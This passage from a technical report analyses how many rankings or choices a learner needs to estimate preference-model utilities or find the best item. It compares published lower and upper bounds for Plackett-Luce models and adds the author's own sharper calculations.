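Here $U_{t,i}$ measures how much answer $t$ can reveal about the sign of weight $i$. It is the KL divergence between the answer's distribution when that weight is positive and its distribution when the weight is negative, given all earlier answers and the least favourable signs for the other weights. The bound holds even when the learner chooses questions adaptively, because a deterministic learner with the same earlier answers asks the same next question under both hypotheses, so only the new answer can help distinguish them. The bound also covers randomised learners, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

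The next step limits the $U_{t,i}$. For a full ranking, Lee and colleagues use the inequality from the discussion of information,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta') \le \frac K2\sum_{a\in S}\big(\phi_a^\top(\theta'-\theta)\big)^2 .$$

Flipping the sign of weight $i$ changes $\theta$ by $2\mu$ in that coordinate, so option $a$ contributes $4\mu^2\phi_{a,i}^2$ to the sum. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. Over all $d$ signs and up to $K$ options, one ranking therefore contributes at most

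$$\sum_{i=1}^d U_{t,i} \le \frac K2\cdot 4\mu^2\cdot K = 2K^2\mu^2 .$$

The learner can concentrate this total on a few signs or spread it over many, but no choice of options can increase it. With $\mu^2=d/(8K^2T)$, the expression under the square root is at most one quarter, so on average the learner gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong. Each wrong sign adds at least $\mu^2$ to the squared parameter error, which gives

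$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\sup_\theta E\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2 \ge \frac{d^2}{32K^2T}.$$

The theorem assumes $T\ge d^2/(8K^2)$, which keeps the length of $\theta$ at or below 1.

### From wrong signs to a bad choice

The learner could estimate $\theta$ poorly and still choose well, so the proof needs one more step. The best option points in the same direction as $\theta$. Its feature vector $\phi^*$ has entries $\pm1/\sqrt d$ and its utility is $\sqrt d\,\mu$. Suppose the learner returns an option with feature vector $\hat\phi$. (If it randomises, $\hat\phi$ is the average and has length at most 1.) Then

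$$\text{gap} = \sqrt d\,\mu\,\big(1-\hat\phi^\top\phi^*\big) \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt d\,\mu}{2}\,\|\hat\phi-\phi^*\|^2 .$$

Lee and colleagues use this inequality to turn any near-optimal choice into an accurate estimate of $\theta$, which the bound on parameter error rules out. Counting signs is shorter. Wherever $\hat\phi$ has the wrong sign, it is off by at least $1/\sqrt d$, so each wrong sign adds at least $1/d$ to the squared distance. With a quarter of the signs wrong, the expected gap is at least $\sqrt d\,\mu/8$, or

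$$\frac{d}{8\sqrt8\,K\sqrt T}\;\approx\;\frac{d}{23\,K\sqrt T}$$

The constant is this report's own calculation. The gap falls like $1/\sqrt T$, although the squared parameter error falls like $1/T$, because the hard $\theta$ shrinks as $T$ grows. Its length stays comparable to the estimation error, so the learner never estimates its direction accurately.

### What the algorithm achieves

Lee and colleagues also give an algorithm, M-AUPO, that chooses options about which it is still uncertain. It keeps a matrix $H_t$ that adds up the curvature of the log-likelihood over past answers. If the data cover the difference between two options poorly, that difference is long in the norm defined by $H_t^{-1}$. The algorithm starts with the most uncertain pair, then adds one option at a time, as long as the set's average uncertainty does not fall and there are fewer than $K$ options. Its gap is at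 most of order

$$\frac dT\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}},$$

apart from logarithms, powers of $B$ and a term that shrinks faster with $T$. If every set has size $K$, this is $d/\sqrt{KT}$.

The factor $1/\sqrt K$ comes from a limit on the total squared uncertainty of the options shown over all $T$ questions. Let $u_t$ be the uncertainty about the most uncertain pair at question $t$. The $K$ options chosen by the algorithm have a total squared uncertainty of at least order $Ku_t^2$. Over $T$ questions, these totals sum to at most order $d\log T$, because every answer shrinks the uncertainty in the directions it covers. The average $u_t$ is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{d/(KT)}$, up to a logarithm. Errors in utility differences are at most $\sqrt d$ times larger, which gives $d/\sqrt{KT}$.

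The upper and lower bounds thus differ by a factor of $\sqrt K$ in the gap and $K$ in the number of questions, or about 3.2 and 10 for ten options. The paper describes this mismatch inconsistently. The abstract in the Lee and colleagues conference record calls the lower bound "near-matching", the introduction reports a match up to a factor of $K$, and the discussion of the theorem claims that the lower bound matches the upper bound when every set has size $K$.

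The evidence that the gap can shrink as $K$ grows comes from the algorithm's guarantee. Lee and colleagues also present the lower bound as formal evidence of this, but a lower bound only limits how small the gap can be. A limit that falls as $K$ grows doesn't show that any method reaches it. For example, the gap is always at least zero, but that doesn't show that any method achieves a gap of zero.

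That guarantee is limited because the algorithm may stop before it reaches $K$ options. Sometimes it should, since a gain proportional to $K$ requires varied options. Suppose one response has feature vector $v$, of length one, and all the others are near-copies with feature vector $-v$. At equal utilities, a ranking of ten such responses has only 2.8 times the information of a single comparison, and even very long rankings have less than four times. The version of M-AUPO that uses the full ranking likelihood would stop at three options here, since a fourth lowers the average (own calculations).

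The faster-shrinking term is also large. For the full likelihood it is $d^2K^4/(\kappa T)$, where $\kappa=e^{-6B}$. With $d=100$, $K=10$ and $B=1$, it exceeds $d/\sqrt{KT}$ until $T$ reaches about $10^{18}$, ignoring constants and logarithms (own calculation). The theorem therefore establishes the benefit of larger sets only for enormous samples, although the large-sample calculations for maximum likelihood below show the same benefit at realistic sample sizes.

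### Where the lower bound loses a factor

The loss occurs in the KL inequality. The Taylor expansion weights each option at each stage of the ranking by its choice probability. Lee and colleagues replace this probability with 1, so each option's total weight over the $K$ stages is $K$.

The true total is 1. The probability that a person picks option $a$ at a given stage, averaged over all possible earlier picks, is the probability that $a$ finishes in that place. Every option finishes in exactly one place, so these probabilities add up to 1. With the three options of utilities 2, 1 and 0, the weakest, C, comes first with probability 0.090, second with 0.208 and third with 0.702. The cruder bound counts C at full weight at every stage, so it counts C three times.

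One detail needs care. The Taylor expansion uses choice probabilities at a parameter somewhere between $\theta$ and $\theta'$, while the sum is exactly 1 only at $\theta$. But two neighbouring corners differ by $2\mu$ in a single weight, so no option's utility changes by more than $2\mu$, and no choice probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{4\mu}$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta') \le \frac{e^{4\mu}}2\sum_{a\in S}\big(\phi_a^\top(\theta'-\theta)\big)^2 ,$$

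which replaces $K$ with a number close to 1 when $\mu$ is small. The utilities do not have to be nearly equal.

The rest of the proof is unchanged. If $\mu\le0.17$, then $e^{4\mu}$ is below 2 and one ranking contributes at most $4K\mu^2$ in total, instead of $2K^2\mu^2$. Setting $\mu^2=d/(16KT)$ again leaves at least a quarter of the signs wrong, and the expected gap is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\mu}{8}=\frac{d}{32\sqrt{KT}} .$$

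For $B\ge1$, this holds once $T$ is at least both $d^2/(16K)$ and $2.2\,d/K$. The lower bound now has the same order as the algorithm's rate for sets of size $K$. This sharper bound is this report's own calculation and appears to be unpublished.

The van Trees inequality provides a check. The information matrix of one ranking has a trace of at most $K-1$, whichever options the learner shows, so the total after $T$ rankings is at most $(K-1)T$ even if every question depends on earlier answers. It follows that

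$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\sup_\theta E\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2 \ge \frac{d^2}{(K-1)T+\pi^2d^2/B^2},$$

which is again of order $d^2/(KT)$, not $d^2/(K^2T)$. For $d=100$, $K=10$, $B=1$ and a squared error of 0.001, this requires at least 1.1 million rankings. The bound from Lee and colleagues requires 3,125 (own calculations).

The table shows how many rankings a learner needs for a gap of 0.1 with $d=100$. The last column gives the large-sample performance of maximum likelihood at the worst $\theta$ for a fixed list of questions, which each contain $K/2$ opposite pairs $\pm e_i$ and rotate evenly through the features. All figures were calculated for this report.

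| $K$ | Lower bound with the factor $K/2$ | Sharper lower bound | Fixed list with maximum likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 489 | 489 | 90,000 |
| 4 | 123 | 245 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 98 | 11,500 |

Both lower bounds have poor constants, so only their change with $K$ is informative. Going from pairs to rankings of ten reduces the actual requirement about eightfold, while the sharper bound falls fivefold and the original one 25-fold. The actual saving is more than fivefold because a ranking of ten involves nine choices and a pair only one.

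### Naming only the winner

If the person names only the best option, the ranking has one stage, so the choice probabilities add up to 1. They add up to $K$ for a full ranking of $K$ options. The bound for naming only the best option therefore has no factor of $K$.

Shamir's lemma makes the proof slightly awkward, because it takes the least favourable signs separately for each weight $i$. In principle, one option could be the likely winner in the calculation for one weight and another option in the calculation for the next. Small utilities prevent this. If $\theta$ has length at most $\frac13$, no option has a choice probability above $2/K$ in a set of $K$, and one answer contributes at most

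$$\sum_{i=1}^dU_{t,i}\le\frac12\cdot\frac2K\cdot4\mu^2\cdot K=4\mu^2 .$$

With $\mu^2=d/(16T)$, the expected gap is at least

$$\frac{d}{32\sqrt T}$$

for every $K$, provided that $T\ge 9d^2/16$ (own calculation). For pairs, this is a little stronger than the ranking bound, which also gives weight to the last place.

Pairs already achieve this order. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024), the learner chooses in advance which pairs people should label, and the learner's gap is at most of order $d/\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. So in the worst case, neither larger sets with winner-only answers nor adaptive questions can improve on a well-chosen fixed list of pairs by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In the example with 100 features, a learner who shows ten options $\pm e_i$ and asks only for the best needs about 90,000 questions, the same number as with pairs.

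Research on online shops has a similar mismatch between bounds. A shop repeatedly chooses which products to display, sees what a customer buys and tries to limit its regret, the total revenue it loses by not showing the best selection. *Optimal Online and Offline Algorithms for Contextual MNL* (2026) reports a 2020 result for products with shared features, with an upper bound on regret of order $d\sqrt T$ and a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T/K$. The average loss per round is therefore between order $d/(K\sqrt T)$ and order $d/\sqrt T$. The calculation for winner-only answers suggests that the factor $1/K$ is an artefact here too, but doesn't prove it, because revenue differs from utility and a shop has to earn money while it learns.

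For $N$ products without shared features, the earlier lower bound on regret was of order $\sqrt{NT/K}$. *A Note on a Tight Lower Bound for MNL-Bandit Assortment Selection Models* (2017) raises it to $\sqrt{NT}$, which matches the regret of known algorithms up to logarithms. The improvement comes from a better KL calculation. The earlier proof compared a set of products with the empty set, while the new one compares it with a set that has one product fewer.

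### Guarantees that got worse with K

Before Lee and colleagues, guarantees for rankings with shared features got worse as sets grew. Zhu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood has a squared design-norm error of at most order $K^4d/T$ for fixed $B$. They think the dependence on $K$ is probably loose and treat $K$ as a small constant. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), by Mukherjee and colleagues, builds on that result. Each question has a fixed list of $K$ answers, and the learner chooses which lists people rank. The paper's bound on the squared error, summed over all pairs in a list, is of order $K^6d^2/T$.

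Thekumparampil and colleagues extend this to any set of $K$ items from a pool of $N$. They divide the pool into blocks of $K/2$ items and combine the blocks two at a time, so that every pair of items appears together in some set. There are at most $4N^2/K^2$ such sets. Multiplying this number by $K^6d^2/T$ gives a total squared error over all pairs of order $N^2K^4d^2/T$.

These bounds cannot describe what the best method achieves, because a learner who receives a ranking of ten options can use the order of just two of them and ignore the rest. That order follows the Bradley-Terry model, so extra options never force a larger error.

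At nearly equal utilities, the large-sample error is easy to work out. In the norm that Zhu and colleagues use, which averages over the pairs in each question, the squared error of maximum likelihood is

$$\frac{2d}{(K-H_K)\,T}.$$

This is $4d/T$ for pairs and $0.28d/T$ for rankings of ten. The table compares the average squared error per pair in these two cases when the learner asks the same number of questions (own calculations from the published formulas).

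| Result | Change from $K=2$ to $K=10$ |
| --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues, full likelihood | 625 times larger |
| *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* | 347 times larger |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | 625 times larger |
| Zhu and colleagues, rank breaking | No change |
| Large samples, full likelihood | 14 times smaller |
| Large samples, rank breaking | 12 times smaller |

Much of the looseness comes from the low weight that Zhu and colleagues, and later Thekumparampil and colleagues, give each pair in a ranking. For large sets, this understates the curvature of the log-likelihood by a factor of order $K$, and the error depends on the square of that factor.

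### Full likelihood or rank breaking

For rank breaking, which treats the pairs in a ranking as independent, Zhu and colleagues prove a squared design-norm error of order $d/T$, without the factor $K^4$. Because the full likelihood has a smaller variance in large samples, they reject the conclusion that this smaller bound makes rank breaking the better method.

At nearly equal utilities one can say how much smaller. The squared error with rank breaking is

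$$\frac{8(K+1)\,d}{3K(K-1)\,T},$$

or $0.33d/T$ for rankings of ten, compared with $0.28d/T$ for the full likelihood (own calculation). The relative loss is the same as with one utility per item. Both errors fall roughly in proportion to $1/K$, so rank breaking keeps most of the benefit of larger sets.

The paper's printed information matrix for the full likelihood is twice the true value because its formula counts each pair of options in both orders, so it needs to be halved before computing these variances. With two options, the formula gives $2p(1-p)zz^\top$, while the Bradley-Terry value is $p(1-p)zz^\top$. Without the correction, the full likelihood would look twice as efficient as rank breaking for pairs, where the two methods are identical (own check).

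Lee and colleagues analyse M-AUPO with both methods and find the same leading rate. Rank breaking makes the term that shrinks faster with $T$ smaller by a factor of $K^4$, but the theorem then requires $K^2$ to be at most about $(5+21B)d$. For $d=100$ and $B=1$, this allows sets of up to 50 options.

Rank breaking also makes it easier to choose the next set, because the average uncertainty in a set becomes a sum over pairs that can be calculated exactly. The full likelihood requires an average over possible rankings, since later choices depend on which options the person has already picked. Lee and colleagues take the smaller remainder as a sign that rank breaking may be more stable, but the large-sample comparison shows that it is less precise.

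### Choosing informative sets in advance

A learner can get these rates without adapting to answers if it picks a good fixed list. The standard approach is D-optimal design. Let $\pi(S)$ be the share of questions that use set $S$. The learner chooses the shares to maximise the logarithm of the determinant of

$$V_\pi=\sum_S\pi(S)\sum_{\{a,b\}\subset S}(\phi_a-\phi_b)(\phi_a-\phi_b)^\top .$$

A larger determinant means a smaller volume of parameter values that are consistent with the data. The same choice also minimises the largest prediction variance over the available sets. For pairs, the optimal design satisfies

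$$(\phi_a-\phi_b)^\top V_\pi^{-1}(\phi_a-\phi_b)\le d$$

for every pair in the pool. After $T$ comparisons between nearly equal options, the estimated utility difference of any pair therefore has a variance of at most $4d/T$. With ten features, 4,000 comparisons bring every standard error down to 0.1 or less, whether the pool contains a hundred pairs or a million (own calculation).

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* combines this property with a bound on the error of the whole parameter vector. Any utility comparison has length at most of order $\sqrt{d/T}$ in the norm defined by the inverse design matrix, and the parameter error contributes a factor of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. Multiplying the two gives the rate $d/\sqrt T$.

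*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* shows why uniform sampling can be much worse than a D-optimal design. Suppose there are $L$ lists of two options, and all but one of them compare the first feature with the third. The remaining list compares the second with the third. Uniform sampling uses that list for one in $L$ questions on average, whereas a D-optimal design gives each comparison half of the questions. With 400 lists, uniform sampling needs 200 times as many questions to measure the rare comparison equally well (own calculation).

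An optimal design never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different sets, which is 55 for ten features. Finding them is difficult because the optimisation has one variable for every possible set. Thekumparampil and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe method, which starts with a distribution over sets and repeatedly shifts weight to the set that would improve the determinant fastest. Checking trillions of sets at every step would take too long, so their algorithm, DopeWolfe, checks a random sample instead. Each step adds at most one new set, which keeps the list of questions short.

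### When only a few features matter

The factor $d$ in all these rates assumes that every feature may matter. If only $s$ of the $d$ weights in $\theta$ are nonzero, the earlier lower bound for fixed pairwise questions is smaller, and Yao and colleagues prove that an estimator can match it. The best worst-case squared design-norm error is then of order

$$\frac sT\log\frac ds$$

when the questions cover all $d$ directions.

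The estimator that achieves this rate maximises the likelihood over all parameter vectors with at most $s$ nonzero weights. In general, this means fitting a separate model for every choice of $s$ features. With ten relevant features out of 1,000 there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ choices, so Yao and colleagues treat the estimator as a theoretical benchmark.

A practical alternative is to maximise the likelihood with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Under conditions on the eigenvalues of the design matrix, this estimator's squared error is of order $(s/T)\log d$, which is nearly optimal. Without those conditions, Yao and colleagues prove only a bound of order $\sqrt{(s/T)\log d}$. In the example, this weaker bound is smaller than the ordinary rate $d/T$ only for fewer than about 14,500 questions, ignoring constants (own calculation).

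The same saving also applies to larger sets, at least for lower bounds with a diagonal design matrix. The number of candidates changes but the KL limits do not. In the design norm based on $V$, the bound is therefore of order $(s/T)\log(d/s)$ for winner-only answers with any $K$, and of order $(s/(KT))\log(d/s)$ for full rankings (own calculation).

These results do not cover a learner who identifies the relevant features early and then asks only about them. Such a learner could have a large advantage in ordinary squared error. A balanced fixed list has an error of at least order $(sd/T)\log(d/s)$, about $46{,}000/T$ in the example, while a learner who knew the ten features from the start could achieve order $s^2/T$, or $100/T$ (own calculations). An adaptive learner's error would fall between the two, since it must also use questions to find the features.

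## Finding the best option or the whole order

Sometimes a learner needs to know only which option is best or how the options rank. It can then stop asking as soon as the answer is clear enough, without estimating every utility precisely. Guarantees for these goals usually take the PAC form, in which the answer is within tolerance $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proofs so far compared candidates after a fixed number of answers $T$. Here the learner stops early when the answers happen to be clear, so $T$ is random and the bounds apply to its expected value.

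### A lemma for learners that decide when to stop

The standard tool is a change-of-measure lemma that Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2016) proved for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes a random reward. In preference learning, the action is a set $S$ of options to show a person, and the reward is the person's answer.

Take two possible truths, and let $P_S$ and $P'_S$ be the distributions of the answer to a question about $S$ under each. Let $T_S$ be the number of times the learner asks about $S$ before it stops. For every event $\mathcal E$ that the learner's data determine, such as "the learner returns A",

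$$\sum_S E[T_S]\;\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P'_S)\;\ge\;\mathrm{kl}\big(P(\mathcal E),P'(\mathcal E)\big),$$

where the expectation is under the first truth and $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)=x\log\frac xy+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-y}$ is the KL divergence between two coin tosses.

The left-hand side is the expected log-likelihood ratio when the learner stops. Each question about $S$ adds $\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P'_S)$ to it on average, and Wald's identity lets us sum these contributions even when the stopping time is random. The right-hand side uses only whether $\mathcal E$ happened, which is a summary of the data and so cannot distinguish the two truths better than the full data. The lemma requires that the learner stop with probability 1 and that the same answers be possible under both truths.

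If the correct answer is A under the first truth and B under the second, a reliable learner returns A with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the first and at most $\delta$ under the second. The right-hand side is then at least $\mathrm{kl}(1-\delta,\delta)$, which exceeds $\log\frac{1}{2.4\delta}$.

Suppose the better of two options wins 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a utility difference of 0.2, and the learner must choose the wrong one at most 5% of the time. The KL divergence between win rates of 55% and 45% is 0.0201 per comparison, and $\mathrm{kl}(0.95,0.05)=2.65$, so the learner needs at least 132 comparisons on average. Stopping when one option is 15 wins ahead takes 136 comparisons on average and gives the wrong answer 4.7% of the time. A test with a fixed number of comparisons needs about 270 (own calculations).

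### Why larger sets hardly help to find the best item

Saha and Gopalan use the lemma to prove that finding a near-best item among $N$ from winner-only answers takes at least order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

questions, for every set size $K$, even if the learner chooses each set in the light of earlier answers. An acceptable item, as before, is one that beats the best with probability above $\frac12-\varepsilon$.

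Their proof compares one true instance with $N-1$ altered ones. Let $R=(\frac12+\varepsilon)/(\frac12-\varepsilon)$ and $r=\log R$, which is about $4\varepsilon$.

- In the true instance, item 1 has utility $r$ and every other item has utility 0.
- In altered instance $a$, for each $a$ from 2 to $N$, item $a$ has utility $2r$ and nothing else changes.

Item 1 is the only acceptable answer in the true instance, since every other item beats it with probability exactly $\frac12-\varepsilon$. In altered instance $a$, only item $a$ is acceptable, for the same reason. The learner must therefore collect enough evidence to rule out each of the $N-1$ altered instances.

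Only questions that include item $a$ can help to rule out altered instance $a$, because IIA leaves the answers to all other questions unchanged. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, raising item $a$ lifts its chance of winning a set of ten from 0.100 to 0.142, if item 1 is not in the set. In general, Saha and Gopalan bound the KL divergence of a question that includes item $a$ by

$$\frac1K\Big(R-\frac1R\Big)^2,\qquad R-\frac1R=\frac{8\varepsilon}{1-4\varepsilon^2}.$$

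This is of order $\varepsilon^2/K$. The factor $1/K$ appears because item $a$ is chosen in only about one question in $K$, so a small change in its utility rarely affects the answer.

The last step adds up the $N-1$ inequalities from the lemma. A question with $K$ items appears in at most $K$ of them, each time with information of order $\varepsilon^2/K$, so its total contribution is of order $\varepsilon^2$ whatever $K$ is. For $\varepsilon\le1/\sqrt8$ the result is

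$$E[T]\;\ge\;\frac{N-1}{256\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

A larger set tests more items at once, but it tests each of them less well.

### Rankings of the best m

When the person orders the best $m$ of the $K$ options, the lower bound falls by a factor of $m$, to order

$$\frac{N}{m\,\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta.$$

The proof treats the answer as $m$ successive choices and adds up their KL divergences. At a stage with $n$ options left, each altered item still present contributes at most order $\varepsilon^2/n$. There are at most $n$ such items, so each stage contributes at most order $\varepsilon^2$, and all $m$ stages together contribute at most order $m\varepsilon^2$.

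The published constants are loose. The table uses the exact KL divergences in the same argument, for 100 items with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$ (own calculations).

| Answer | Published lower bound | With exact KL divergences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better of 2 | 328 | 6,560 |
| Best of 10 | 328 | 3,250 |
| Full ranking of 10 | 33 | 425 |

The sharper bound halves when people choose the best of ten options instead of the better of two, and larger sets could not reduce it much further. The gain is similarly limited for parameter error, where naming only the winner cannot give twice the total information of a pairwise choice. A full ranking of ten reduces the bound 15-fold.

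### Algorithms that nearly match

Saha and Gopalan's simplest algorithm, Trace-the-Best, keeps a current champion. It shows the champion together with $K-1$ challengers many times and finds the item that wins most often. That item replaces the champion if it wins more than a fraction $\frac12+\frac\varepsilon2$ of the questions that either of the two wins. The algorithm then repeats this with the next $K-1$ challengers.

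The set size cancels here too. The most frequent winner among $K$ items wins at least $1/K$ of the questions, so showing a set $t$ times gives at least $t/K$ comparisons between that item and the champion. The algorithm needs about $\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$ comparisons, so it shows each set about $\frac{2K}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$ times. But it goes through only about $N/(K-1)$ sets, so the total number of questions is of order $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac N\delta$.

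For 100 items and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, this means 1.3 million questions with pairs and 730,000 with sets of ten (own calculation). These totals are more than 200 times the sharper lower bounds, so theory leaves the actual number very uncertain, even though the totals and the lower bounds grow in almost the same way with $N$, $K$ and $\varepsilon$.

Two other algorithms have a smaller logarithmic factor. Divide-and-Battle splits the items into groups of $K$, keeps the winner of each group and repeats, which takes order $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac K\delta$ questions. Halving-Battle keeps the better half of each group. It reaches the lower bound's order, $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$, but it must be able to show sets smaller than $K$. When each answer ranks the top $m$ items, modified versions of Trace-the-Best and Divide-and-Battle need $m$ times fewer questions.

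Saha and Gopalan conjecture that a learner who must always show exactly $K$ items cannot avoid the factor $\log\frac K\delta$. This is true at least for $K=N$. Suppose one unknown item is better than the rest by $r$. Identifying it takes $\log N$ nats of information, and each answer about all $N$ items provides only about $8\varepsilon^2/N$ nats. The learner therefore needs on the order of $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log N$ questions even if $\delta$ is fixed (own calculation). For large $N$, a learner who can use only the full set does worse than one who can use only pairs.

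### Other kinds of noise

The algorithms above rely on IIA, which holds for Gumbel noise but not for most other distributions. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, replace it with a weaker condition. If item $i$ has a utility $\Delta$ higher than item $j$, then in every set of $K$ that contains both, $i$ must win at least $1+c\Delta$ times as often as $j$. The constant $c$ depends on the noise distribution and is 1 for standard Gumbel noise. Their algorithm then finds an item within $\varepsilon$ of the best utility after order

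$$\frac{N}{c^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac K\delta$$

winner-only questions.

They show that this is nearly optimal across all noise distributions with a given $c$, but larger sets can still help under some of them. With Gaussian noise, the winner among ten equally good options gives 4.1 times the total information of a pairwise comparison, and the winner among a hundred gives ten times. The MNL figures are 1.8 and 2.0 (own calculations). Gaussian noise has thinner upper tails than Gumbel noise, so an item that beats many rivals is less likely to have won because of one very large error.

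### Ranking all the items

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, extend the problem to ranking all $N$ items. They scale the weights $e^{u_i}$ so that the largest is 1, and accept a ranking if every pair in the wrong order has weights that differ by less than $\varepsilon$. With winner-only answers, the number of questions is of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac N\delta,$$

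and with top-$m$ rankings it is $m$ times smaller. Algorithms match both bounds. Apart from the logarithm, a complete ranking costs no more than finding one near-best item.

In the hard case, one reference item sits in the middle, with half of the other items slightly better and the rest slightly worse. Each altered instance moves one item from the worse half to the better half. Used as before, the lemma gives a factor of only $\log\frac1\delta$. To get $\log\frac N\delta$, Saha and Gopalan consider only symmetric learners, whose behaviour does not depend on the items' labels. A symmetric learner is equally likely to leave any one of the better items out of the better half. There are about $N/2$ such mistakes and their total probability is at most $\delta$, so each has a probability of at most about $2\delta/N$. For 100 items and $\delta=0.05$, this raises the logarithmic factor in the proof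 from 1.6 to 5.5.

Restricting the analysis to symmetric learners does not increase the number of choices needed in the worst case. Any learner becomes symmetric if it shuffles the labels before it starts, and the average number of choices over shuffles cannot exceed the original learner's worst case (own argument).

One algorithm that matches the lower bound, Beat-the-Pivot, first finds a near-best item and then includes it in every later question. It estimates how often each other item beats this pivot and sorts the items by these estimates. When each question compares two items, the second-stage comparisons form the star graph from the discussion of separate utilities.

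### When every question shows every item

Alovisetti and colleagues consider the case where each question shows all $K$ items, so $N=K$. They accept a ranking if every pair in the wrong order differs by less than $\varepsilon$ in utility. Their results cover Gumbel, Gaussian, logistic and other log-concave noise with variance at most $V$. For the standard Gumbel noise of the MNL model, $V=\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

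With full rankings, the worst case takes order $V/\varepsilon^2$ questions, up to logarithms, however many items there are. The lower-bound proof needs only two candidates: either item 1 is better than all the others by $\varepsilon$, or item 2 is. One ranking has a KL divergence between them of at most $\pi^2\varepsilon^2/V$, which is $6\varepsilon^2$ in MNL units. For small $\varepsilon$, the actual value is close to

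$$\frac{K-H_K}{K-1}\,\varepsilon^2,$$

compared with $\varepsilon^2/2$ for a direct comparison of the two items (own calculation). A ranking of ten is therefore worth 1.6 direct comparisons for deciding which of these two items is better, and no ranking is worth more than two. Its advantage is that it helps with all the other pairs at the same time.

The algorithm for full rankings splits each ranking into pairs and estimates how often each item comes before each other item. It stops when all the estimates are precise enough to reveal any utility difference of $\varepsilon$. It requires the bound $V$ but not the shape of the noise distribution.

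With winner-only answers, the requirement rises to order

$$\frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which any item wins. The $K$ winning probabilities add up to 1, so $P_{\min}$ is at most $1/K$ and the number of questions is at least of order $KV/\varepsilon^2$. It can be far higher, because one very attractive item can take nearly all the wins.

To prove this, Alovisetti and colleagues give two weak items the utilities $\varepsilon/2$ and $-\varepsilon/2$ and ask the learner which has the higher utility. They make a third item attractive enough that the weakest item wins with only a preset probability $P_{\min}$. Swapping the two weak items changes the answer's distribution only when one of them wins, so the KL divergence per question is of order $P_{\min}\varepsilon^2/V$. The change-of-measure lemma gives the bound.

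The winner-only algorithm estimates each item's winning probability and stops when the relative error of every estimate is small. Its confidence intervals use the observed variance, which is low for an item that rarely wins. With Hoeffding intervals, which ignore the variance, the number of choices needed would grow with $1/P_{\min}^2$ instead of $1/P_{\min}$.

The table gives the minimum expected number of questions needed to decide which of two items is better when their utilities are 0.1 and −0.1 and the permitted error probability is 5% (own calculations). The eight other items all have utility 0 in the first case, while one of them has utility 5 in the second case.

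| Question and answer | All ten items similar | One item far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ranking of all ten | about 85 | about 85 |
| Winner among all ten | 660 | 10,400 |
| Direct comparison of the two | 133 | 133 |

The dominant item hardly affects full rankings, because the person still orders the remaining nine after placing it first. When the person picks only a winner, the dominant item gets 94% of the wins, and those answers don't show which of the other two the person prefers. A learner who can choose the sets can avoid this by leaving the dominant item out.

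### Why the two ranking results do not conflict

For $K=N$, Saha and Gopalan show that on the order of $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac N\delta$ winner-only questions are enough to rank all the items. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that the number needed can grow without limit as $P_{\min}$ shrinks. Both results are correct because Saha and Gopalan define the acceptable ranking error in terms of weights, while Alovisetti and colleagues define it in terms of utilities.

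In the second case of the table, after scaling the largest weight to 1, the two items have weights 0.0074 and 0.0061, a difference of 0.0013. With a weight tolerance of 0.05, any order of the nine weaker items is acceptable, so a learner only has to find the dominant one. With a utility tolerance of 0.05, the learner must also put these two items in the right order, since their utilities differ by 0.2. Alovisetti and colleagues argue that the weight-based definition hides the real difficulty of learning from winner-only answers. That definition is enough for a shop that will display only its best product, but someone who wants the full order needs the utility-based one.

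Whether the tolerance is set in weights, utilities or winning probabilities matters much less for finding the best item. An item whose weight is $1-\varepsilon$ has a utility about $\varepsilon$ below the best, and beats it with probability about $\frac12-\frac\varepsilon4$. Near the top, the number of questions needed therefore has the same order of magnitude under all three.

If the utilities are bounded, the ranking results also agree up to logarithms. Saha and Gopalan prove that errors in weights and errors in pairwise winning probabilities are equivalent up to constants if the weights are bounded away from zero. If every utility lies between $-B$ and $B$, the smallest weight is at least $e^{-2B}$ and $P_{\min}$ is at least $e^{-2B}/K$. For fixed $B$, the winner-only requirement of Alovisetti and colleagues is then of order $K/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithms, the same as Saha and Gopalan's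 with $N=K$ (own calculation).

Even without that step, the two results have the same form for full rankings of all $N$ items. Setting $m=N$ in Saha and Gopalan's bound gives a bound of order $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac N\delta$, which depends on the number of items only through the logarithm.

### When one item stands out

The worst case for finding the best item is a set of nearly equal items. If the best item is far ahead, the learner needs fewer questions and larger sets become useful. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* gives an algorithm whose number of questions depends on the actual weights $w_i=e^{u_i}$, scaled so that the best item has weight 1. To find the best item exactly from winner-only answers, it takes order

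$$\frac{W_K}{K}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{1}{(1-w_i)^2}\,\log\frac K\delta$$

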